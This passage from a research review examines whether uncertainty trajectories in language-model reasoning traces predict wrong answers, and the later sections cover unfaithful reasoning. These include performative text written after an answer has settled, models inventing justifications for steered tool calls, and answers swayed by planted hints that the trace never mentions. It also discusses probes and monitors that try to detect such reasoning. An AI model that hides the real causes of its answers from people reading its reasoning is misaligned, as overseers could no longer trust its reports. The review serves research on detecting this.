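where each drop counts only if entropy falls by more than 0.01 nats from one token to the next. The model receives the bonus only when its answer is correct. A second phase of training rewards answers that are shorter than other attempts at the same question.

For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy averaged over five benchmarks and four runs rose from 63.0% to 66.1%. The 68.4% in the main results is from the best of the four runs. Standard reinforcement learning on correctness gave 64.2%. After the first phase, drops larger than 0.5 nats were roughly twice as frequent on GSM8K, up from 6.5 to 12.8 per 100 tokens, so a threshold on these drops set before training would no longer work. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether the drops still distinguish right from wrong answers after training.

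They did check whether the model had learned to make entropy rise and fall artificially, but the check is weak. They found that total rises and total drops stayed about equal, which is almost inevitable because the totals can differ only by the change in entropy between the first and last tokens. That change is at most about 12 nats, while the totals run to hundreds. They also found fewer changes of direction per trace, but the traces had become shorter, and the rate stayed at roughly 42 to 46 changes per 100 tokens.

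It is also unclear how much the bonus rewarded entropy drops, because the paper caps it at 0.5. Before training, a typical GSM8K trace of about 2,076 tokens already had around 135 large drops, which would have earned at least 2.6 without the cap. If the published settings are right, almost every correct answer received the maximum bonus, regardless of how its entropy changed.

The clearest evidence that training can spoil the signal comes from models rewarded for certainty alone. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used four such rewards, including Self-Certainty and low entropy, to train the same distilled model to write code. They compared the resulting models with a version rewarded for passing tests. After 100 steps, responses from the models rewarded for certainty shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. Accuracy rose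 briefly with some of the rewards, then levelled off or fell.

After 105 steps, certainty had increased for both right and wrong programs, and the two groups overlapped more than in the model rewarded for passing tests. The rank-biserial correlation, which measured the separation between the groups, equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so the greater overlap means the certainty scores had become worse at ranking right programs above wrong ones.

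In other experiments too, greater certainty came with lower accuracy. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), two small models became more certain while their accuracy on MATH fell to zero. *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) reports that, of the models compared, the one trained on Self-Certainty was the most certain and the least accurate. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), rewarding low entropy works only when the model already gives good solutions a useful probability and its confidence correlates with correctness.

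ERR+ avoids part of this problem by giving the bonus only for correct answers. But correctness is checked only after the model has written its answer, so training that makes sharp drops more common in correct traces may also make them more common in wrong ones. Researchers could test this by measuring the AUROC of the drops on new questions before and after training.

Training on correctness alone may also weaken the signal. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that such training makes a model overconfident because the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct trace, although a model that divided its probability among several correct traces would earn the same reward. Still, *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) found that a model lost most of its token entropy within 20 steps of standard training. Jin and colleagues found that the average negative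 log-probability of the chosen tokens fell only from 1.05 to 0.92 over 100 steps, so the effect seems to depend on the training settings.

### From school mathematics to frontier models

School mathematics probably makes these detectors look better than they would on harder problems. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of two Llama models, TokUR's AUROC fell from about 0.74 on GSM8K to between 0.57 and 0.62 on harder mathematics. Grünefeld and colleagues note that GSM8K is old enough that the models may have trained on it, and their results on ProntoQA were less consistent.

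Stronger models also make so few mistakes on easy questions that most warnings would be false. In Thoria and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.5-9B failed only 1.1% of GSM8K questions. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.80 and its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width. In 1,000 answers with 11 errors, a threshold that catches half the errors would also flag about 116 right answers, so about one warning in 20 would be correct.

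The tests by Thoria and colleagues are more relevant to frontier models because they include harder questions and larger models, among them Qwen3.5-122B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The signals had some value in these tests. For Gemma 4 31B, which failed 22% of the science questions, the full trace had a PR-AUC of 0.40, nearly twice chance but too low to identify errors reliably. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also no longer frontier models, and they returned only the 20 most probable tokens, which makes average entropy less accurate.

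Only developers can make most of these measurements on current commercial models, because outsiders have restricted access to token probabilities and reasoning traces. Developers would also need labelled answers, because both groups trained a separate classifier for each model and dataset. Neither group tested whether a classifier trained on one model works on another, or still works after the same model is trained further.

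## Do trajectories beat confidence measured at the end?

Zhao found that the shape of the uncertainty trajectory predicted errors better than the uncertainty left at the end. But that advantage appears at only one setting of the comparison, and sampling noise can produce much of the apparent shape.

### Five answers after every step

Zhao had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write one reasoning trace for each of 300 GSM8K problems. After each step, Zhao sampled five completions from the model and computed the entropy of their final answers. If four answers agree and the fifth differs, the entropy is 0.50 nats. A trace is monotone if entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next, so a trace whose five answers agree after every step is also monotone.

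Monotone traces were right more often in this experiment and in three others.

| Model and problems | Number of problems | Share monotone | Accuracy, monotone | Accuracy, not monotone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, GSM8K sample | 300 | 73.7% | 68.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen, all of GSM8K | 1,319 | 68.1% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 500 | 27.0% | 63.7% | 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K sample | 300 | 39.7% | 72.3% | 37.6% |

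On MATH-500, accuracy also fell as the number of entropy rises grew, from 63.7% with none to 43.4% with one, 24.2% with two and 9.7% with three or more. In contrast, the total drop in entropy from the first step to the last had almost no correlation with correctness in the first experiment (−0.06, p = 0.31). Zhao concludes that whether entropy keeps falling, rather than how far it falls, predicts a right answer.

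A rise in entropy is an imprecise warning sign. In the first experiment, it flagged 79 answers, of which 42 were wrong, and missed another 69 wrong answers. (The paper reports that 42 of the flagged answers were right, but its accuracy figures imply 37.) On all of GSM8K, about 82% of the flagged answers were right.

The first experiment also looks unrepresentative. Qwen answered 63.0% of its 300 problems correctly, but about 89.5% of the full test set they came from. A random sample of 300 would almost never differ that much, so something else must have changed, perhaps how the program read the answers. When Zhao repeated the experiment with three other random seeds, overall accuracy was higher, and monotone traces were again more accurate than other traces, by 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 percentage points. The mean of these gaps is 9.1 points, less than half the original 21.9, so the usual gap on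 GSM8K seems to be about 10 points.

### One coverage level or all of them

Zhao's comparison with other signals uses the first 300 problems. Each signal ranks the answers from most to least reliable. The system then gives only the top-ranked answers, and coverage is the share of questions it answers. The table shows how far accuracy rises above 63.0% when coverage is 73.7%. The last column averages the error rate over all coverage levels, so lower is better.

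| Signal | Gain at 73.7% coverage (points) | Average error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monotone or not | +5.8 | 0.311 |
| Number of rises | +5.8 | 0.311 |
| Largest rise | +5.8 | 0.340 |
| Trace length, shorter first | +2.6 | 0.310 |
| Entropy at the final step | +2.2 | 0.313 |
| Model says whether its answer is right | +0.3 | 0.395 |
| Random order | −0.1 | 0.398 |
| Total entropy drop | −0.6 | 0.408 |
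| Model states its confidence | −0.6 | 0.368 |

The first column compares monotonicity with final entropy at 73.7% coverage. This is exactly the share of monotone traces, so it is the one coverage level where monotonicity has a natural cut-off. Even there, monotonicity leads by only 3.6 points, or eight questions.

Averaged over all coverage levels, monotonicity, final entropy and trace length perform about equally well. Their average error rates differ by only 0.001 to 0.003, which is negligible given that a random ordering of these 300 answers would have an average error rate of 0.37, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Final entropy and length must also do better than monotonicity at some other coverage levels, or their averages would be worse. One reason could be that monotonicity gives all 221 monotone traces the same score. Zhao ordered them by total entropy drop, which is a poor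 guide to correctness, so a better tie-breaker might improve the result.

The table also leaves out the average log-probability of the tokens in the first reasoning step, which needs no additional sampling. Its correlation with correctness was 0.166, compared with 0.200 for monotonicity and 0.093 for final entropy. Zhao set token probabilities aside as poorly calibrated because the formulas for turning them into confidence gave nearly the same value for every problem. Recalibration could correct this without changing the ranking.

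Zhao also reports that this confidence becomes less calibrated as reasoning proceeds, with ECE rising from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. But only long traces have an eighth step, and long traces are less accurate. If average confidence stays nearly constant, as Zhao says it does, that lower accuracy alone will raise ECE.

### What does monotonicity measure?

An entropy estimate from five samples is so rough that it can rise when the model's uncertainty hasn't changed. Suppose a model always has a 90% chance of giving one answer and a 10% chance of giving another. All five samples agree 59% of the time, split four to one 33% of the time, and split three to two 8% of the time. The estimate therefore rises from one set of five samples to the next 27% of the time.

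These false rises add up over a trace. Zhao's traces had about five steps on average. With five measurements, a model whose belief stays at 90% would produce a monotone trace only 18% of the time, compared with 82% for a belief that stays at 99%. If answers held with 99% probability are right more often, monotone traces will be more accurate even if the belief never changes within a trace. The count of rises would then be an indirect measure of average uncertainty. Zhao didn't compare it with average answer entropy, the obvious way to check this.

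Longer traces also have more chances to fail to be monotone. With ten measurements, a constant belief of 99% would produce a monotone trace 64% of the time instead of 82%. In Zhao's data, 81.2% of traces with up to three steps were monotone, compared with 64.7% of those with six or more.

Zhao's robustness checks don't rule out sampling noise. The gap stayed at 21.9 points for every tolerance from 0 to 0.10 nats, and Zhao presents this as evidence that the choice of tolerance isn't critical. But when all five samples contain a readable answer, entropy can take only seven values, and the closest two are 0.105 nats apart, so no tolerance up to 0.10 could have changed the result.

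Zhao also compared three, five and ten samples. The share of monotone traces fell from 84.3% to 73.7% to 69.8%, while the gap stayed between 21 and 23 points. The paper suggests that real rises are easier to detect with more samples, but noise has the same effect at these sample sizes, because more samples allow more possible entropy values. If belief stays constant at 90%, entropy appears to rise 20% of the time with three samples, 27% with five and 34% with ten.

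Other checks are more favourable to Zhao. Monotonicity still predicted correctness after adjustment for trace length, with a partial correlation of 0.18. It also still helped predict correctness in a regression that included both length and final entropy, and in another that included agreement among three separate traces as a measure of difficulty. So length and final entropy don't fully explain the signal, but average uncertainty still might.

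The amount of uncertainty may still matter despite the result for total entropy drop, because a small drop can mean either that the model began certain or that it made no progress. On an easy question, all five samples may agree from the start, so entropy can't fall. On a hard question, entropy may start high and fall a long way before the model settles on a wrong answer. Zhao's data are consistent with this: the average drop was 0.59 nats for right answers and 0.68 for wrong ones.

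### Self-consistency on the same budget

Zhao estimates that measuring monotonicity uses about 1,500 tokens per question, one-eighth as many as self-consistency with 40 traces. But self-consistency can rank answers with far fewer traces. When Zhao ranked questions by the agreement among three traces, accuracy at 73.7% coverage was 70.6%, with 831 tokens per question. Five traces gave 69.7% with 1,386 tokens, and monotonicity gave 68.8%. These differences amount to only a few questions, so the methods are about equally accurate, but three traces use little more than half as many tokens as measuring monotonicity.

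Taking the majority answer of three traces also raised accuracy on all 300 questions from 63.0% to 66.0%, whereas checking monotonicity only identifies answers to withhold. Using only the first two changes in entropy would reduce the tokens Zhao's method needs to roughly 1,000, but the accuracy gap fell to 16.7 points. Zhao still claims that the trajectory has the advantage of showing where the reasoning may have gone wrong, but a false rise in entropy would point to the wrong place.

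Self-consistency identified failures much better than token-level uncertainty when Thoria and colleagues compared them on graduate-level science questions. They tested Gemma 4 31B and two Qwen3.5 models, with 15 traces per question. Self-consistency had a PR-AUC of about 0.78, compared with 0.42 for uncertainty features from a single trace. The comparison favours self-consistency, which uses 15 times as many traces.

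Combining agreement with features computed from token probabilities raised PR-AUC by 0.026 to 0.045 over agreement alone in three comparisons. With only 198 questions, the confidence interval for each gain included zero. A small gain might still be useful, because the model already computes token probabilities when it generates the traces. But it wouldn't show that the shape of the trajectory matters, because these features are averages and maximums.

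### How much is length?

When trace length strongly predicts correctness, a complicated trajectory score may only be measuring length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested this for DeepConf, the method that discards weak traces. DeepConf averages the model's confidence in its next token over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each trace by its lowest average. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote 16 traces for each of 200 MATH-500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. Mallappa compared right and wrong traces for the same problem, so differences in problem difficulty couldn't affect the result.

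| Score | AUROC, MATH-500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter trace | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length alone did better than DeepConf's score on MATH-500 and tied with it on GSM8K. After adjustment for length, the confidence score was no better than chance.

Longer traces tend to have lower minimum confidence partly for a mathematical reason. Token confidence drifts slowly up and down, and a longer trace gives it more chances to reach a low point. Mallappa tested this within single traces to avoid comparing different kinds of reasoning. As the measured part of a MATH-500 trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, confidence in its lowest window fell by 0.74 on average. When Mallappa shuffled the same confidence values, which removes slow drifts, the minimum fell by only 0.15. In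 an artificial signal with the same drifts but random timing, it fell by 1.10. The minimum can therefore fall even if the model doesn't lose confidence as the reasoning goes on.

One feature was still somewhat predictive after adjusting for length. Confidence fluctuated more from token to token in wrong traces, and this fluctuation had an adjusted AUROC of about 0.55 on both datasets. But combining it with length didn't improve the AUROC over length alone.

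The average level of uncertainty often predicts errors better than sudden changes do. *REWIND* (2026) found that, across repeated responses to MATH-500 questions, average token entropy separated wrong responses from right ones with an AUROC of 0.746, higher than peak entropy or the largest jump between neighbouring tokens. Among questions with both right and wrong responses, average entropy was higher for the wrong ones 88% of the time. Question difficulty can't explain that difference, because the responses being compared answer the same question, but response length could explain some of it. In Mallappa's experiment, average confidence also did no better than chance after adjustment for length.

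### Adding the path to a strong final measure

Zhao's final entropy is a weak measure of final-answer confidence. By the last step the model has usually written its answer, so five completions tend to repeat it whether it is right or wrong. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that answer entropy was low at the end of both correct and incorrect traces. A better test would compare the trajectory with the exact probability the model assigns to its answer, after recalibrating that probability on questions with known answers.

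Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, came close to such a test. They used two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four multiple-choice benchmarks. After each line of reasoning, they forced an answer and recorded the probability of the option that the model eventually chose. They then averaged these probabilities over the trace, giving later lines more weight:

score = Σ wᵢqᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(βi/T)

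Here qᵢ is the probability after line i of T, and β sets how strongly the average favours later lines. The weighted score had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.92. Average token entropy and two similar statistics computed over the whole output had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.59 on the same traces.

This shows that answer probabilities predict errors much better than average token uncertainty does on these questions. It doesn't show that the path of those probabilities adds anything, because Yu and colleagues didn't report the AUROC of the last probability alone. When they tested different values of β on Llama 3 8B, AUROC rose as the weight moved towards the end, then levelled off at a β of 5 to 10. With five lines of reasoning and β = 10, the last line has 86% of the weight. The last probability might therefore do nearly as well as the full score.

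In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to learn which confidence patterns distinguish correct traces from incorrect ones. Its only input was the token confidence values from up to the last 2,048 tokens of each trace. On questions that weren't in its training data, it separated correct from incorrect traces better than the average of the same values did. Short windows near the end of the trace were the most informative.

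The practical gain was small. Liu and colleagues used the network's scores to weight the votes of 128 traces per question. Accuracy rose from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Each test had 300 questions, so the gains were about two questions on GSM8K, one on MATH and two on MMLU. The researchers didn't compare the network with trace length, which the network may have been able to detect from the padding added to short traces. In Mallappa's experiment with the same model, 75% of the GSM8K traces that reached an answer were shorter than 2,048 tokens.

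The closest thing to a direct test of whether trajectories add information uses internal activations instead of uncertainty. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), a classifier predicted correctness from the activations at the final-answer marker with an AUROC of 0.81. Adding trajectory features raised this to 0.852, but the reported spread of ±0.039 was about as large as the gain. The number of reasoning steps alone gave 0.649. The trajectory features mainly described the end of the trace, since the late features combined the activations at the marker with the change over the last step.

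Combinations of signals can also fail on new tasks. Althoubi trained a combination of six confidence signals on MATH-500, and it brought no improvement on the other four benchmarks. Althoubi also tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks. In none of these 280 comparisons did weighting beat majority voting after correction for multiple tests. Weighted and unweighted votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, so even a signal with a good AUROC could rarely change the answer.

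Final confidence can fail too. Althoubi found that in Qwen3-8B, a higher answer log-probability predicted a right answer when reasoning was off but a wrong one when it was on. A trajectory could easily beat a baseline that is higher for wrong answers, so the baseline needs recalibrating for each model and mode. None of these studies both adds trajectory features to a recalibrated final confidence and controls for length, so it remains open whether the trajectory adds anything. In theory, it can't if the final confidence already reflects everything in the trace.

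### A fair test

A fair test would start with a strong final measure and find out how much each addition improves it. Researchers could fit four regressions on the same traces:

- trace length alone
- length and recalibrated final-answer confidence
- length, final confidence and average uncertainty over the trace
- all of these, plus shape features such as the number of rises

An improvement at the third stage would show that the trace contains useful information missing from final confidence. Only an improvement at the fourth stage would support Zhao's claim about shape.

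Each method should also use the same amount of computation. Zhao's method generates about 25 short completions per question, so the alternatives could use those tokens for more completions at the end, or for about five more complete traces. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of one forced answer might be enough. If it works as well as the 25 completions, there would need to be another reason to spend the extra computation on a trajectory.

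Researchers could separate real rises in uncertainty from sampling noise by drawing two independent sets of completions after every step. A real rise should usually appear in both sets, unlike one caused by noise. They could also simulate traces with constant beliefs and the same lengths and average entropies as the real traces. If rises in the simulated traces predict errors as well as rises in the real traces do, the order of the measurements doesn't improve the prediction.

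Comparing traces of similar length would help control for length, the other main confounder, but those traces may still differ in other ways. *U-Space* describes a stronger control, which inserts extra reasoning tokens while keeping the question and answer fixed. The extra tokens shouldn't change how certain the model is, so an uncertainty score that moves steadily as the trace gets longer is responding to length.

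The test should include many traces per question and report results both across questions and within each question, to distinguish detecting hard questions from detecting failed attempts at the same question. Researchers should fit the regressions on some tasks and test them on others. They should also report how many of the answers flagged by each score are wrong, with the same number of answers flagged for every score.

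Such a test would need about 3,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC improvement of 0.03. This estimate assumes Zhao's mixture of right and wrong answers and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the two scores. Under those assumptions, with only 300 questions, each AUROC and the difference between them would have a standard error of about 0.035.

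## Can trajectories expose guesses and reasoning that did not produce the answer?

Checking answers against an answer key can't identify guesses or answers that the stated reasoning didn't produce, because both can be correct. However, an accumulation model suggests what their trajectories might look like.

If a model has its answer before it starts to reason, the evidence begins close to a bound. The bounds in the coin example were log-odds of ±2.94. If a forced answer before any reasoning already has log-odds of 2.5, or a probability of 92%, the total needs to rise by only 0.44 to reach the nearer bound. If the 92% is accurate, about 97% of such traces will end at that bound, and most of them will show high confidence throughout.

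A guess could arise in two ways. First, the model may answer before the total reaches a bound, say at log-odds of 0.5, or 62%. Final-answer confidence already reveals this kind of guess, so the trajectory adds nothing. Second, the drift may be zero and noise may carry the total to a bound. Final confidence can't reveal this kind of guess. The decision takes longer on average, but a difference as small as the one in the earlier table would be hard to see in a single trace.

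Easy questions complicate the first prediction because they also produce flat paths. A model that knows the capital of France is as confident before reasoning as after it, yet the trace may still give its real grounds for the answer. A flat path shows that the text added little to the model's confidence, not that the stated grounds are false. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers have flat paths, 450 because the questions are easy and 50 because the model took the answer from a hint it never mentions. Unmentioned hints then account for only 10% of the flat paths.

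### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

Researchers first used forced answers on reasoning traces to test faithfulness. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes into them to see whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the missing or altered text.

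Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer, whether or not it was correct, from part of its trace. They used forced answers, a probe on the model's activations, and a monitor. The monitor was a second language model that read the text so far and named an answer only if the reasoning model seemed to have settled on one.

Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On MMLU, where most questions need only recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, while the monitor caught up much later. They call the text generated before the monitor catches up performative, because it reads like deliberation although the model is already confident. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods were much worse at predicting the final answer at first,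 and they improved together. The paper measures performativity as the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. This difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for gpt-oss-120b.

This measure can't distinguish performative reasoning from easy questions. If a probe is already right 90% of the time before the reasoning starts, it can improve by only 10 points, while the monitor starts near zero. The two rates must then differ, even if the trace accurately describes the model's reasons for its answer. The comparison of model sizes also points to difficulty as an explanation. On the same MMLU questions, the probe predicted the final answer less accurately at the start in smaller models, for which the questions are presumably harder, and it began near chance in the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters).

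In two of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1 had high confidence early on, but its later reasoning changed the answer in only one. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, it had over 90% confidence in its answer before writing anything. It then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times without any change in confidence. In a question about Python 3, it reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right only for Python 2, then identified the difference between the versions at step 38 and switched answers. Before that step, the second trace would also have looked like performance.

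Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked more directly at whether an early answer is fixed. They trained probes to predict five small instruction-tuned models' final answers to yes-or-no questions from activations just before the reasoning began. The probes' AUROCs were 0.99 to 1.00 when the models judged whether a statement contained an anachronism, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most.

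Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 model-task combinations, so the models seldom needed the text. But when Cox and colleagues substituted reasoning that contained a mistake, more than half the answers on the anachronism task changed in every model. An answer can therefore be almost perfectly readable in advance and still change in response to contrary evidence. This fits a starting point near the bound better than a decision that has already been made.

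### Tool choices and steering

Similar evidence comes from models that can call tools (outside programs such as a weather service). Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool. Before the first reasoning token, the probes' AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The choice read out at that point matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, though the models may have changed their choice in the remaining cases.

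Many of these choices may have been easy. The prompts list the available tools, and sometimes the list is empty or contains nothing that fits the request. A probe could do well by recognising such prompts, without detecting a decision.

The researchers also tried to change the decisions by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. The vector was the average difference between activations that preceded a tool call and those that didn't. The abstract gives a range of 7% to 79% for the share of decisions that steering flipped. In the detailed results with reasoning switched on, the strongest steering flipped 11% to 79%, depending on the model, benchmark and direction, and weaker steering flipped as few as 3%. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

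When steering flipped the model's decision, the model often wrote a justification for the new one. For example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. When the researchers steered Qwen3-4B towards tool calls on one benchmark, two language-model judges agreed on how to describe 58 of the flipped traces. In 53 of those, they judged that the model had invented facts or intentions to support the call.

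These results show that a model can write plausible reasons for a choice that steering pushed it into, but not that the unsteered choice was complete before the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the steering vector from activations before the reasoning, but added it while the model read the prompt and again at every token it generated. In a diffusion model of decision-making, a constant push changes the drift as well as the starting point. Testing the starting point alone would have required steering only before the first reasoning token.

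### Text written after the answer has settled

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for performative text at each reasoning step in nine open models on seven benchmarks. They used the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text by then. The two measures agreed on only 61.9% of steps.

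The researchers then ran five overlapping detectors on the mismatches. Of everything flagged, 58.0% were what the researchers call confabulated steps, in which the model's commitment hardly changes while it continues to write. They interpret these mostly as text written after the model has settled on an answer.

Li and colleagues checked their method against two other techniques for reading activations. Patchscopes agreed with the logit lens on about 75% of steps, and a trained version of the lens agreed on at least 99%. Commitment thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 gave similar results. In the most useful check, they replaced the text of steps that only the confabulation detector had flagged. Accuracy fell by just 0.2 percentage points (p = 0.78), less than when they replaced neighbouring or random steps, so the final answer seems not to depend on much of this text.

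It is less clear that the model had already committed to an answer. The measure tracks the probability of the correct answer, so it would miss a model that settled early on a wrong one. Confabulated steps are described only as steps where this probability hardly changes, which includes steps where it stays near zero. Li and colleagues also report that 85% of confabulated steps occurred without "premature convergence", their term for locking on to the answer at least two steps before writing it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has usually finished deciding.

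Some of the scores look like artefacts. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the agreement between text and commitment was 0.895 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 0.193 for the 14-billion version and 0.897 for the 32-billion version. The 14-billion version's low score seems more likely to come from a difference in how the models format their answers than from a loss of faithfulness at that size.

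Li and colleagues also disagree with Boppana and colleagues about difficulty. Boppana and colleagues found that text and internal confidence matched most closely on hard questions, where reasoning is most useful. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, Li and colleagues found less agreement where reasoning raised accuracy more (r = −0.42). That correlation depends heavily on one planning benchmark, and the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, was −0.25 and not statistically significant. The correlation was negative within each of the five models, but with only seven benchmarks per model, no single one of these results is firm. Boppana and colleagues' finding rests on a comparison of only two benchmarks. The two papers also measure different things, since one follows the model's own final answer and the other the correct answer.

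### Does written doubt do any work?

Even if much of a trace is performance, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* that phrases such as "Wait, is that correct?" affect the reasoning that follows. They say reasoning often goes wrong without any visible contradiction, so nothing prompts the model to look back. Once the model has written down a doubt, it can respond to that doubt in later tokens.

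Kim and colleagues took wrong traces from two Qwen3 base models, cut them at various points and inserted a short expression of doubt that didn't identify the mistake. About 15% of the wrong traces then ended in the right answer. The advantage over letting the model continue without the insertion was largest when the cut came nine-tenths of the way through the trace, because uninterrupted traces were almost never corrected after that point.

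Written doubt can therefore change an answer, but it is a poor sign that the answer is wrong. When reasoning models corrected themselves without any visible error, they were on a wrong path only 24.4% of the time on average. The insertion experiment also used only wrong traces, where changing the answer can't do any harm. The paper goes too far in claiming that uncertainty can't influence later text until the model writes it down, since later tokens can draw on activations from earlier positions as well as on the words.

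Boppana and colleagues provide some evidence that doubt reflects the model's internal state. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces had 2.0 reconsiderations, realisations or reversals per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. The abstract's claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief overstates this roughly twofold difference. Within a trace, the timing was inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in confidence on MMLU but not on the science questions, while gpt-oss-120b's tended to come before such shifts. This inconsistency fits the earlier finding that "wait" is about as common after the commitment boundary as before it.

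Another way to test whether an answer is still open is to try to change it. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) combined steering with resampling in Llama 3.2 3B. At each token of a trace, they substituted likely alternatives and completed the text many times to see which answers followed. In their main example, a book costs 25.00 and sells for 25.75, a profit of 3%. When the model wrote that it would now calculate the "loss", the probability that it would answer 3% profit collapsed, and steering towards that answer stopped working at the same word.

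The model's answer, a 3% loss, was wrong, but its reasoning was faithful, because the word written in the trace seems to have caused the answer. An error detector should therefore flag this trace, but a detector of unfaithful reasoning should not.

Zur and colleagues report a correlation of 0.57 between the success of steering and the probability of the target answer, but it is based only on tokens from this one trace. In a second experiment with ten questions, they predicted the distribution of future answers from activations at each token. The prediction error was 0.11 with Llama's activations and 0.19 with those of another model, Gemma 2 2B, reading the same text. Llama's activations may therefore contain information about its coming answer that the text doesn't. But the two models may differ in how well they represent the text, and the test tokens came from the same ten questions as the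 training tokens.

### Answers swayed by planted hints

Planted hints let researchers label reasoning traces without relying on whether the answer is right. They ask a question twice, once with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If the model switches to D but doesn't acknowledge the hint in its trace, the trace has left out something that influenced the answer.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, come closest to testing trajectories on such answers. They forced eight open models to answer after every reasoning step and recorded the probability of the model's final answer each time. They expected this probability to start high and stay high when a model had followed a hint without acknowledging it, because the hint should have determined the answer before the reasoning began.

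In the models trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning, the confidence paths were flat whether or not the model acknowledged the hint. In models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, confidence in the hinted answer often rose during the reasoning, whether or not the model acknowledged the hint. The shape of the path depended on the type of model and was a poor indicator of faithfulness.

The distilled models' confidence may rise during reasoning simply because they can't give a sensible answer without it. When forced to answer without reasoning, they were right on only 19% or 20% of commonsense questions with five options, which is chance. With reasoning, they were right on 66% to 86%. If that is the reason, their confidence would rise even when a hint determines the final answer. The published curves are also averages, so they don't show how well a path would identify a single answer swayed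 by a hint.

Other evidence suggests that a hint can influence a model throughout its reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) chose 40 questions on which a hint towards a wrong answer had influenced a distilled DeepSeek model. For each question, they took one trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then gave the model increasingly long portions of that trace, but not the hint, and sampled 100 continuations from each portion. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the change.

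In accumulation terms, this hint looks more like a small extra drift than a head start. Some rise was inevitable because the researchers selected only traces that ended at the hinted answer, but that selection doesn't explain why the rise was gradual. The gradual rise also complicates the label "unfaithful". The model's written reasoning left out one cause of the answer, but it did help produce that answer, since the same text could sway the model even after the researchers had removed the hint.

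Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used a better design for testing detectors. They hinted at every option in turn, including the correct one, and compared two groups of answers that both matched the hint. In one group the model had switched to the hinted option, and in the other it would have chosen that option anyway. They excluded traces that mentioned expert or metadata hints. A detector can't tell the two groups apart just by checking whether the answer agrees with the hint.

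Their probes on activations from the end of the reasoning separated the two groups better than GPT-5-nano did by reading the whole trace. Probes on activations from before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano. In a harder version of the task, which also included answers that did not follow the hint, these early probes had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82.

But a model is more likely to switch when it can't reliably answer the question, so the probes may partly detect uncertainty about the question. Final-answer confidence might detect that uncertainty too, but Mirtaheri and Belkin didn't compare it with the probes.

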